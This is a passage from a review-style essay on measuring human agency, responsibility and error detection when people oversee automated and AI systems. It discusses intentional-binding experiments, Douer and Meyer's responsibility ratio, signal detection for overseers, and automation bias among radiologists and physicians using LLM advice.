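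Full automation is the hardest condition to interpret. Participants had no key press to time from, so they judged the interval between the engagement signal (a light and a sound) and the final message. *Interplay of Agency and Ownership* made a similar comparison, between two sounds and a button press followed by a sound, and warns that the difference might come from how the brain combines the senses rather than from agency. It is therefore safer to set aside the last step, to full automation.

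The other three conditions are the most informative part of the experiment. In all three, the manoeuvre depended on the participant pressing the same button, and the participant saw the same light and message. Participants lost first the choice of heading and then the task of setting it, and their estimates rose at each step. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, as does the match between expected and actual results that the comparator model emphasises.

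Other experiments support the role of choice. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes one in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options and weakest when they had only one. In another, both people who acted on orders and those who gave them felt less agency, which is relevant to military command.

Differences in attention could also explain the flight results. People who have just chosen and set a heading may pay less attention to the passing of time than people who have been waiting to press a button, and the experiment can't rule this out. It also can't show how pilots would respond, because its thirteen participants were not pilots and had nothing at stake. Each person's average for a given condition and delay also rests on only three estimates.

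The missing effect at 750 milliseconds is puzzling because earlier studies had found binding mainly at short delays. Berberian and colleagues propose that binding appears within a range of delays that depends on the task and on what people are used to. They could also have missed a small effect because they ran so few trials. Either way, the experiment is of little use as a guide to controls that respond in under a second.

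### When assistance strengthens the feeling

Automation can strengthen the sense of agency as well as weaken it. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) discusses a game by Wen and colleagues in which participants steered a dot and the computer ignored their wrong commands. Participants felt more in control with this help than when the computer obeyed every command. They had less control by any ordinary standard, since some of their commands had no effect, but the dot went where they wanted.

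Ueda and colleagues, whose work the same paper describes, found that the sense of agency grew as automation increased from low to medium levels, then fell once automation exceeded about 90%. Performance kept improving beyond that point, but participants could no longer credit themselves with it. This seems compatible with the flight simulator results, because Wen's participants were still steering and could mistake the computer's corrections for their own skill, whereas each increase in automation in the simulator visibly removed a task. *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (2026) likewise cites studies in which people who only edited generative AI's output felt much less in control. The radiologist who corrects drafts is in a similar position.

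Vantrepotte and colleagues tested whether a machine's reliability matters. They recruited 40 people and analysed data from 34. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. They chose the direction on some trials and had to follow the system's choice on others. Some systems performed worse than the participants, some about as well and some better. On half the trials, the systems displayed a confidence score from 1 to 100. A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay between the two. The researchers left out agency ratings because people who had just reported feeling in control might rate the system as more acceptable.

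Binding was stronger when the system displayed its confidence. It also varied with the system's reliability, but only when participants could see the confidence scores. Participants found more reliable systems more acceptable. These results may support explaining what machines do. However, on trials where the system chose, participants had to press the key even if they saw a low score, so any increase in binding on those trials would mean that they felt more in control without having more influence.

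### The dispute over what binding measures

The term "intentional binding" implies that intention produces the effect. Critics think people perceive two events as closer together in time whenever they believe one caused the other, whether or not anyone intended either event.

In *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding*, Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues (2013) tested whether the brain combines cues to judge the times of a press and a tone. If the press causes the tone, the time of each is evidence about the time of the other. The brain might then perceive each event at a weighted average of the available cues, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. If so, a fainter tone should seem to shift further towards the press, because the brain relies less on the sound itself. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* goes further and makes judged causation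 central to these shifts. In that model, the brain can take even an involuntary movement to be the cause of a tone.

Several experiments support the critics. Suzuki and colleagues had participants in virtual reality passively watch a copy of their own arm press a key, and found the same shortening as when people acted. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* reports no significant difference in children aged 4 to 11 between events the child started and events a machine started. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the early studies had methodological flaws, and that the effect of intention was rather small when later studies found one.

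*Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (Desantis, Hughes and Waszak, 2012) tested a related assumption, that binding arises because the brain predicts the specific result of a movement. In one condition, each of two keys always produced its own tone. In another, either key could produce either tone, so participants controlled when a tone would sound but did not know which it would be. If specific predictions caused binding, it should have been stronger with the predictable tones, but the researchers found no such difference. A second experiment, in which the tone sometimes broke a pattern that participants had learned, led to the same conclusion. These results complicate the use of binding to test the comparator model.

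Render and colleagues report that different indirect measures do not seem to capture the same thing and often do not match people's explicit ratings. They also report that action binding and effect binding are uncorrelated, so adding the two together, as in the example above, may combine unrelated quantities.

#### Binding during learning

*Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) examines how binding changes as people get better at a task. Online participants played farmers who had to discover how long to wait before harvesting a crop, and won or lost a penny on each attempt. Every key press produced a tone after 300, 600 or 900 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay. Only harvests close to the ideal time were likely to succeed under strict feedback, while less accurate ones often succeeded too under lenient feedback.

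In the first two experiments, binding fell as participants settled on a waiting time, but only when the feedback was lenient. It did not fall this way when participants only listened to pairs of tones. In the third experiment, the tone sounded as participants learned whether the harvest had succeeded, and binding no longer fell. The fourth experiment reproduced both results in a single group of people. Binding also rose unexpectedly with strict feedback, a result the researchers treat with caution. The analysis of each experiment included between 23 and 27 participants.

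Seghezzi and colleagues suggest that people closely monitor the link between an action and its result while they are exploring or learning something useful from the result, and less closely once the action is routine. Participants' binding fell even though their influence over the tone stayed the same, since the key produced the tone on every trial. In earlier research that the paper cites, people who performed better at a coordination task rated their control higher, so practice may raise ratings of control while lowering binding. Expert pianists, however, show more binding than non-musicians. Weak binding in an experienced nurse could mean that she has lost interest in the pump, or only that programming it has become routine.

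#### Human partners and a computer partner

*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) most directly challenges the use of binding to measure the feeling of control with machines. The study recruited 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor towards one of two virtual buttons, and pressing a button produced a tone after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds. Sometimes a student controlled the cursor alone. Sometimes two students shared it, so that it sat midway between their hands and each felt a pull towards the other. At other times the partner was a computer, which picked a button at random and drew the student's hand to it.

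At the end, students rated how intentionally they felt they had pressed the button, from −3 to +3. The ratings averaged 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer. If binding measured this experience, the time estimates should have differed in the same way. For the 41 students in the analysis, the estimates averaged about 495, 518 and 488 milliseconds respectively, and the differences were not significant. Students perceived the interval much the same way when they had just been dragged to a button as when they acted freely.

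Within the human pairs, binding was related to reported agency. The 22 students who said they had pressed the button intentionally showed stronger binding than the 19 who said they had not, and they also tended to lead the movement. The researchers found no such relationship with the computer, but this comparison is weaker because all but two students rated their agency negatively in that condition, leaving hardly any variation to relate to binding.

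Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how predictable the movement is. The computer pulled smoothly and regularly, so students could anticipate the moment of the press without controlling it. A partner who leads can also anticipate the press better than one who follows. They concede that students may have followed the computer intentionally, which would mean some intention was present. Predictability doesn't easily explain the flight simulator results, though, because participants in three of the conditions pressed the button themselves and could anticipate the press equally well in each.

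When students shared control, their estimates drifted towards the middle of the range. With a human partner, they judged the 300-millisecond delay to be 387 milliseconds on average and the 700-millisecond delay to be 661. An average over all delays hides this loss of precision, which affects how researchers should analyse such data.

#### The defenders' reply

Seghezzi and colleagues, who include one of the discoverers of the effect, accept much of the criticism. They agree that binding can occur between any two associated events, but claim that voluntary action adds to it. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis that found an effect of intentional action alongside other influences, notably predictability. They also mention a failed replication, apparently of the virtual reality study. They recommend checking whether the factor that differs between the conditions compared in each experiment is plausibly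 a component of agency, and combining binding with explicit ratings.

Some further evidence that intention plays a role is ambiguous. *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* reports that people watching somebody else's movement estimated the interval at 542 milliseconds when they believed the movement was intentional and 560 milliseconds when they believed it was not. The observers were not acting, so this effect of belief can hardly be a measure of their own agency.

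The defenders' reply is reasonable for laboratory work, where researchers can match conditions closely. It is much less helpful to a hospital comparing two pumps, which will differ in their delays, sounds, buttons and familiarity to the nurses, all of which may affect binding. If nurses show 40 milliseconds more binding with one pump than with the other, the hospital cannot conclude that they have more control over it, or even that they feel more in control.

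### Felt control and catching a machine's errors

In security-critical work, the sense of agency matters most if it affects what operators do. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that losing it may help explain the out-of-the-loop problem. They argue that people monitor events they control more closely than other events, so an operator who no longer feels in control may stop checking. They also cite studies in which the brain responded less strongly to the consequences of an action when the sense of agency was reduced.

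Studies of driving provide the most realistic evidence. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers took significantly longer to brake in an emergency when using cruise control than when controlling their speed themselves. Wen and colleagues discuss a study of cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road, but some still failed to stop the car from hitting an object in its path. Wen and colleagues conclude that mental engagement is what matters, and that drivers can hold the wheel and watch the road without being mentally engaged.

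This is good evidence that drivers respond badly when they supervise automation, but it only weakly supports the idea that a lost sense of agency is the reason. The automation changed what drivers were doing as well as how they felt. A driver on cruise control may brake late because her foot is further from the pedal, or because she trusts the system. For these studies, the reviews report braking times and collisions, not measurements of felt control. The brain studies are limited in a different way, because they concern people monitoring the results of their own actions, whereas an operator has to notice faults in what a machine does.

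Feeling in control might even make matters worse. Pagliari and colleagues note that illusions of control are common when people work with machines and might be useful if they keep operators engaged, although inducing them raises ethical questions. But these illusions could just as well make operators complacent. Wen's participants felt more in control because the computer was hiding their mistakes, and people in that position may be slow to notice when the computer starts making mistakes of its own.

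No direct test of the link between felt control and performance has turned up in this literature, and Berberian and colleagues left the question to future research. The experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues comes close, because participants rated how far they agreed with the system's choice on trials where it chose. Such data could show whether people with stronger binding were more likely to disagree when the system was wrong.

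A better test would change only the operator's feeling of control and keep their task and authority fixed. Changing the input device might do this, since tapping an arm increased binding without changing what the action did. Researchers would then introduce machine errors at unpredictable moments and record how many the operators caught, how quickly they caught them, and how often they overrode the machine when it was right. They would need to measure the feeling of control with ratings as well as binding, and to test experienced operators as well as volunteers.

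## Measuring a person's actual influence on the outcome

An operator has influenced an outcome if acting differently would have changed it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes one way to turn this idea into a number. A person's causal responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is how many other people's actions would have to change before the person's own action became decisive. Suppose three analysts vote unanimously to shut down a server, and two votes are enough. Each analyst scores 1/2, because one colleague would have had to vote the other way for that analyst's vote to be decisive. After a vote of two to one, each analyst in the majority scores 1.

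This method works badly for people who supervise machines. If no report can enter a patient's record without a radiologist's signature, her signature is always decisive, and she scores 1 even if she signs every draft without reading it. Douer and Meyer object that the method scores one known set of actions and ignores chance, whereas a designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average over many uncertain cases.

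### The responsibility ratio

Their own model measures how much uncertainty about the final action remains once the machine's output is known. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If the final action Z takes each possible value z with probability p(z), its entropy in bits is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is 0 if the action is always the same, and 1 bit if there are two equally likely actions. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for somebody who already knows Y. (Douer and Meyer print a slash where most authors use a vertical bar.) In the full model, Y covers everything the machine measures, concludes and selects. For a machine that only gives one of two recommendations, Y is the recommendation, and the operator's share of responsibility is

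Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The score is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the action and 1 if the action is statistically independent of it. Douer and Meyer assume that nothing inside the system adds noise, so they attribute to the person any variation in the action that the machine's output does not explain, including variation caused by a slip of the mouse.

As an example, suppose software recommends raising a drug dose in half of all cases and leaving it alone in the other half, and a nurse overrides both recommendations equally often. The final actions are then also evenly split, so H(Z) is 1 bit and the score equals H(Z|Y). If she overrides 20% of the recommendations,

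H(Z|Y) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72

If she overrides 5% of the actions, she scores 0.29, and if she overrides 1%, she scores 0.08. The score falls by a factor of nine when the override rate falls by a factor of twenty, so it is not the percentage of actions she changed.

A hospital could calculate the score from a log of recommendations and actions. Without a log, researchers can try to estimate the inputs by surveying operators, as *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) demonstrates, but it notes that many roles have too few people to survey. The calculation also assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over time, so Douer and Meyer suggest using only periods when performance has settled. That is difficult in computer security, where an attacker may change methods because the old ones have become familiar.

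### What the ratio leaves out

The score contains no information about whether the operator's overrides were right. Suppose the software in the example is right 80% of the time, whichever recommendation it gives:

| What the nurse does | Overrides | Score | Right actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the wrong recommendations | 20% | 0.72 | 100% |
| Overrides at random | 20% | 0.72 | 68% |
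| Overrides only right recommendations | 20% | 0.72 | 60% |
| Never overrides | 0% | 0 | 80% |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 | 20% |

A nurse who overrides at random scores as high as one who catches every error, even though random overrides do more harm than never overriding. In the last row, the nurse reverses every recommendation and still scores 0, because her action is predictable from the recommendation.

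A careful nurse can also score 0 if she checks every recommendation and agrees with all of them. She has not changed any dose, but she might have stopped a fatal one if the system had recommended it. The ratio measures the influence she had in the recorded cases, which can be much less than the influence she could have had.

The model also does not account for time. Douer and Meyer point out that it can give the same score to a system that waits for the operator's approval (level 5 in Sheridan and Verplank's list) and to one that goes ahead unless the operator stops it (level 6).

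### Judging a single decision

After an accident, investigators often have only one decision to judge, so they cannot calculate an entropy. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives the example of the Swiss bank UBS, which reported losses of over $2 billion from unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning, given how many warnings are false.

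One proposal uses two scores. The first measures how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares the probabilities a rational person would assign using all the available information with the probabilities they would assign using the machine's output alone and using the person's own observations alone. The second measures how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew.

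In the worked example, 20% of cases are genuine problems. An alert system detects 69% of these and raises a false alarm in 7% of the other cases, so an alert alone implies a 72% probability of a problem. The operator has observed something that alone implies a 1% probability. Together, the alert and the observation imply 8%. The operator contributes 79% of the information, even though the machine is normally the better detector. The operator ignores the alert, and the problem turns out to be real. With the example's payoffs, ignoring the alert had an expected value of 7.6 and acting on it −8.4, so the decision gets the top score for reasonableness despite the bad result.

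Judging a decision by what the operator knew at the time is sound, but the formula for reasonableness is flawed because the score depends on the units used for payoffs. The formula raises e to the power of the difference in expected value between the chosen action and the best one. Acting on the alert would have scored e⁻¹⁶, which is practically zero. If an investigator divided every payoff by 100, the same action would score e⁻⁰·¹⁶, or 0.85. The score for information is limited in practice because investigators can rarely know what probabilities an operator had in mind. It therefore describes an ideally rational person, which is why Douer and Meyer offer it as a benchmark.

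### Overseers as detectors of errors

Signal detection theory addresses whether people intervene in the right cases, which the responsibility ratio omits. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI, with wrong outputs as the signals and right outputs as the noise. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the overseer reports an error given the same evidence.

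In the simplest version, every output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. The suspiciousness of right outputs follows a bell curve, and that of wrong outputs follows a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The overseer flags everything above a cut-off, and the criterion, c, is the distance of that cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from the hit rate (the share of wrong outputs the overseer flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of right outputs the overseer flags):

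d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For an overseer who flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5 and c about 0.5. The positive c means she is reluctant to flag. If her sensitivity (d′) were the same but c were 0, she would flag 78% of wrong outputs and 22% of right ones.

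Whether she should flag more depends on how common and how serious errors are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. With her present cut-off, she catches 12 of them and flags 98 correct outputs by mistake. With a c of 0, she would catch 16 and flag 217 by mistake. Douer and Meyer's papers give the standard formula for the best cut-off, which multiplies the ratio of correct outputs to wrong ones (49 here) by how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. By that formula, her present cut-off is best if missing an error is about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss could kill a patient, she should probably flag more.

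Evaluations that report only accuracy hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues this using the example of two forensic analysts who search thousands of files for suspects with different AI systems. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each analyst checks 100 files, half of them relevant. The first misses 20 relevant files and wrongly flags 5 others, while the second misses 5 and wrongly flags 20. Both are right 75% of the time and have a d′ of 1.5, but their criteria are 0.5 and −0.5. The first is more likely to let a guilty person go, and the second is more likely to cast suspicion on an innocent one.

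The distinction might also help explain why the benefits of training overseers and displaying confidence scores seem inconsistent, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes. Training that only made people more suspicious would lower c without raising d′, so they would catch more errors but also reject more good outputs. Whether that counted as an improvement would depend on what the researchers measured.

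A low d′ may not be the overseer's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as signal detection, but distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are visible in time and whether the overseer can notice them. Even a skilled radiologist who sees the software's draft but not the scan can detect little beyond contradictions within the draft.

All of these calculations require someone to establish which outputs were wrong. This is often possible for a drug dose but harder for fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system that invites three of ten female candidates and four of ten male ones. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which the system's provider may count as unfair. It is unclear whether the employer's overseer has to accept the provider's standard, and without an agreed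 standard nobody can say whether letting the result stand was a miss. The numbers are also so small that inviting one more woman would make the two rates equal.

### Override rates and planted errors

Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. If the overseer in the example rejects everything she flags, her overreliance rate is 40% and her underreliance rate is 10%. Both rates come from the same data as d′ and c.

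Researchers also distinguish two kinds of response to alarm systems. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) use "compliance" for responding to an alarm and "reliance" for turning to other tasks while the system is silent. The two can change independently. A nurse who hears many false alarms may stop responding to alarms but still assume that silence means nothing is wrong, so a single measure of her trust in the system would be misleading.

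Organisations can usually count overrides more easily than errors, because counting overrides doesn't require knowing who was right. The override rate alone is almost impossible to interpret, however. Here are two invented operators who each review 1,000 outputs:

| | Attentive operator, good machine | Passive operator, poor machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 18 | 10 |
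| Right outputs overridden | 2 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs that get through | 2 | 90 |

If both machines' recommendations were evenly split and the operators overrode both kinds equally often, they would also have the same responsibility score, 0.14.

A tester can distinguish the attentive operator from the passive one by using seeded errors, which are wrong outputs deliberately mixed in with the real ones. If the tester seeded 50 errors of the same kind as the machine's own, the attentive operator would catch about 45 and the passive one about 5. The tester also needs outputs known to be right, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

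Designing such a test involves compromises. If an operator catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%, so the tester needs to plant many more. But if the tester packs them into a short session, so that half the outputs are wrong instead of one in fifty, a sensible operator will flag outputs on weaker evidence and flag far more of them. The tester will then overestimate how vigilant she is in ordinary work. Planting one error per hundred outputs avoids most of this problem, but planting a hundred errors then takes 10,000 outputs. The tester must also be able to withdraw any error the operator has missed before it reaches a patient or a network. Where that is impossible, the test has to be run in a simulator, where people may be more alert than usual.

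The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking it. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, but can't tell whether anyone would press the button in time. The alternative is an empirical test, which involves watching overseers at work and recording whether they detect and correctly override bad outputs. Langer and colleagues warn that this takes money and expertise, that results may not transfer to another setting, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results.

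An overseer can catch errors without improving outcomes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS (2025)). The overseer who caught 12 of 20 errors also flagged 98 correct outputs. If each flag reversed the output, 106 outputs would end up wrong, compared with 20 if there were no overseer. If each flag instead sent the case to a second reader who was always right, 8 would end up wrong. The only way to find out whether oversight improves outcomes is to compare results with and without it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists this comparison among its measures.

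They also list the time people take to resolve a problem. The average can be misleading because it leaves out problems that nobody noticed. Suppose a pump controller develops ten faults, each of which becomes dangerous after 30 seconds. If nurses stop six of them after 20 seconds and never notice the other four, the average time to intervene is 20 seconds, which is within the limit, even though four faults became dangerous. The share of faults that operators stop before the deadline is a better measure. The time should be counted from the start of the fault rather than from the alarm, because a late alarm leaves the operator less time to act.

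### Measured, felt and assigned responsibility

Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper compares people's actual contribution with what they thought they had contributed. In the first of two experiments, 60 students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed the output of a classification system. The researchers made the rectangles harder to tell apart for half the students, who had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1, than for the other half, who had a d′ of about 2.3. Every student worked with one system of each quality for 100 trials, and only the second 50 of each 100 counted towards their performance.

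The responsibility model predicts how much a perfectly rational person would contribute. If the person and the machine have the same priorities and the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, the person's share falls below 20%. The table compares these predictions with the students' measured shares. It also shows how the students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, their own contribution and the responsibility of another person in the same position.

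| Student | System | Optimal share | Measured share | Own contribution | Another person's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Accurate | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The weak students with the accurate system had almost four times as much influence as they should have had, and the extra influence made their results worse. They reached a d′ of 2.0 with the system, but the system alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to copy the coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. A hospital that tried to maximise its staff's responsibility scores could therefore harm its patients.

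In the second experiment, 30 weak students used two accurate systems. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other was set to avoid missing defects even if that meant many false alarms, so it flagged about 80% of all items, and only half of those were defective. The students' measured share was 43% with the first system and 85% with the second, compared with predicted shares of 12% and 73%. Their ratings of their own contribution were also higher with the second system, at 4.2 compared with 2.3.

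Across the six conditions in the two experiments, average ratings and measured shares correlated at 0.94, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the students' averages rose and fell together, because the researchers put both measures on a common scale before comparing them. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, which few operators do. Their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on their measured share, so operators who misjudge a machine's quality may also misjudge their own influence. The questions were about using and relying on the system's indications, not the sense of agency that intentional binding is supposed to capture.

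Douer and Meyer also report that students judged another person's responsibility much as they judged their own. The two sets of ratings follow a similar pattern, but in every row of the table the rating for the other person is at least one point higher. The wording may explain the gap, because students rated how much they had contributed themselves, but rated whether another person "remains responsible" for the process. People may well think someone is still responsible after contributing very little.

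Studies of realistic settings suggest that an operator can have little influence on an outcome and feel little responsibility for it, yet still take most of the blame. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* asked members of the public to rate how responsible a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer were for an accident, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and whether the driver could have taken control successfully. Participants blamed drivers even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes how people who share a task unconsciously leave part of the responsibility to their co-workers, and notes that this also happens when the co-worker is a machine.

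## Medical staff and patients working with automated systems

Researchers can plant errors in tests of clinicians more easily than in tests of most other operators, because they can use written cases or old scans with a known diagnosis without harming patients. In most such tests, a machine gives advice and a clinician decides what to do with it. Some clinics have instead installed software that checks clinicians' decisions as they make them, and a few machines dose insulin or cut tissue themselves under supervision. A clinician's influence on the treatment depends partly on whether she can still change it after the machine produces its output and whether she does so.

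### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues published one of the clearest experiments on automation bias in medicine in the journal *Radiology* in 2023. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

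| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it compares them with correct suggestions rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap is the benefit of correct ones. Also, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product.

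Newer work confirms the general pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which wrongly marked harmless features of blood vessels as aneurysms (bulges that can burst). Inexperienced readers called the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the annotations, but in only 7 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune to this bias. Experts may also find it easier to dismiss a false mark, because they can inspect the specific spot, than to doubt an overall rating.

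*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons that radiology residents gave for revising their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and about as often that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason. A log of final ratings doesn't show whether a resident looked at the image again and used her own judgement, or just felt reassured and added nothing to the AI's output.

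### Wrong diagnoses from language models

Many recent trials test large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

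Three physicians who did not know which doctors had received flawed recommendations scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

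These averages cover all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors given flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors. The effect may be larger among doctors who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps, but flawed advice still reduced doctors' accuracy after 20 hours of training.

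Explaining an AI's advice does not reliably prevent it from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites trials in which doctors using an LLM did not clearly outperform the LLM alone. Researchers have since started to test prompts that encourage doctors to scrutinise AI advice, as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

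Another possible safeguard is to show doctors the sources behind an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. They gave 16 questions each to 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The physicians answered each question alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

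The average hides a large difference between answers that seemed well supported and answers that did not:

| Situation | What the physician should do | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | Adopt CORA's answer | 93 of 121 did (77%) | 17 of 50 did (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | Keep their own answer | 8 of 23 did (35%) | 23 of 25 did (92%) |

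The physicians used citations to decide what to believe rather than deferring blindly. This was sensible, and CORA was right more often when its sources supported it. But the habit left them poorly protected against wrong answers that seemed to have support.

The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random. A physician who already found an answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge them separately. The study also had no comparison group that simply answered every question twice, so some of the overall gain might come from reconsidering the question.

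The Pakistani trial used GPT-4o and the dermatology study used Llama-4 Scout, both of which are already old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the total harm, but that isn't much evidence of how doctors respond to the mistakes that remain. Doctors may even get worse at catching mistakes as these become rarer, because doctors have less reason to keep checking.

### AI Consult, a check that runs in the background

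Another way to limit how much a system's advice sways clinicians is to show them less of it. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reviews every visit but interrupts only when it detects a serious problem. Most of the network's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and often have no senior colleague to ask. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope that suggested an infant had a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

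*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sends what a clinical officer has written so far to GPT-4o whenever she fills in an important field of the medical record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

- Green means that the model has found no concerns, and appears as a tick.
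- Yellow means moderate concerns, and appears as a bell that she can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem, and appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.

A red alert resembles a soft limit on an infusion pump because the clinician can acknowledge it and leave her decision unchanged. Like the physicians who used CORA, she records her own answer before the model's comment arrives.

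Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. The developers then considered running the check when a patient was sent to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and, despite having full authority to change the plan, found it uncomfortable to do so. Early versions also showed red alerts too often, for instance when the clinician had not recorded patient history that Penda's clinics don't routinely collect.

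#### Fewer errors in the records

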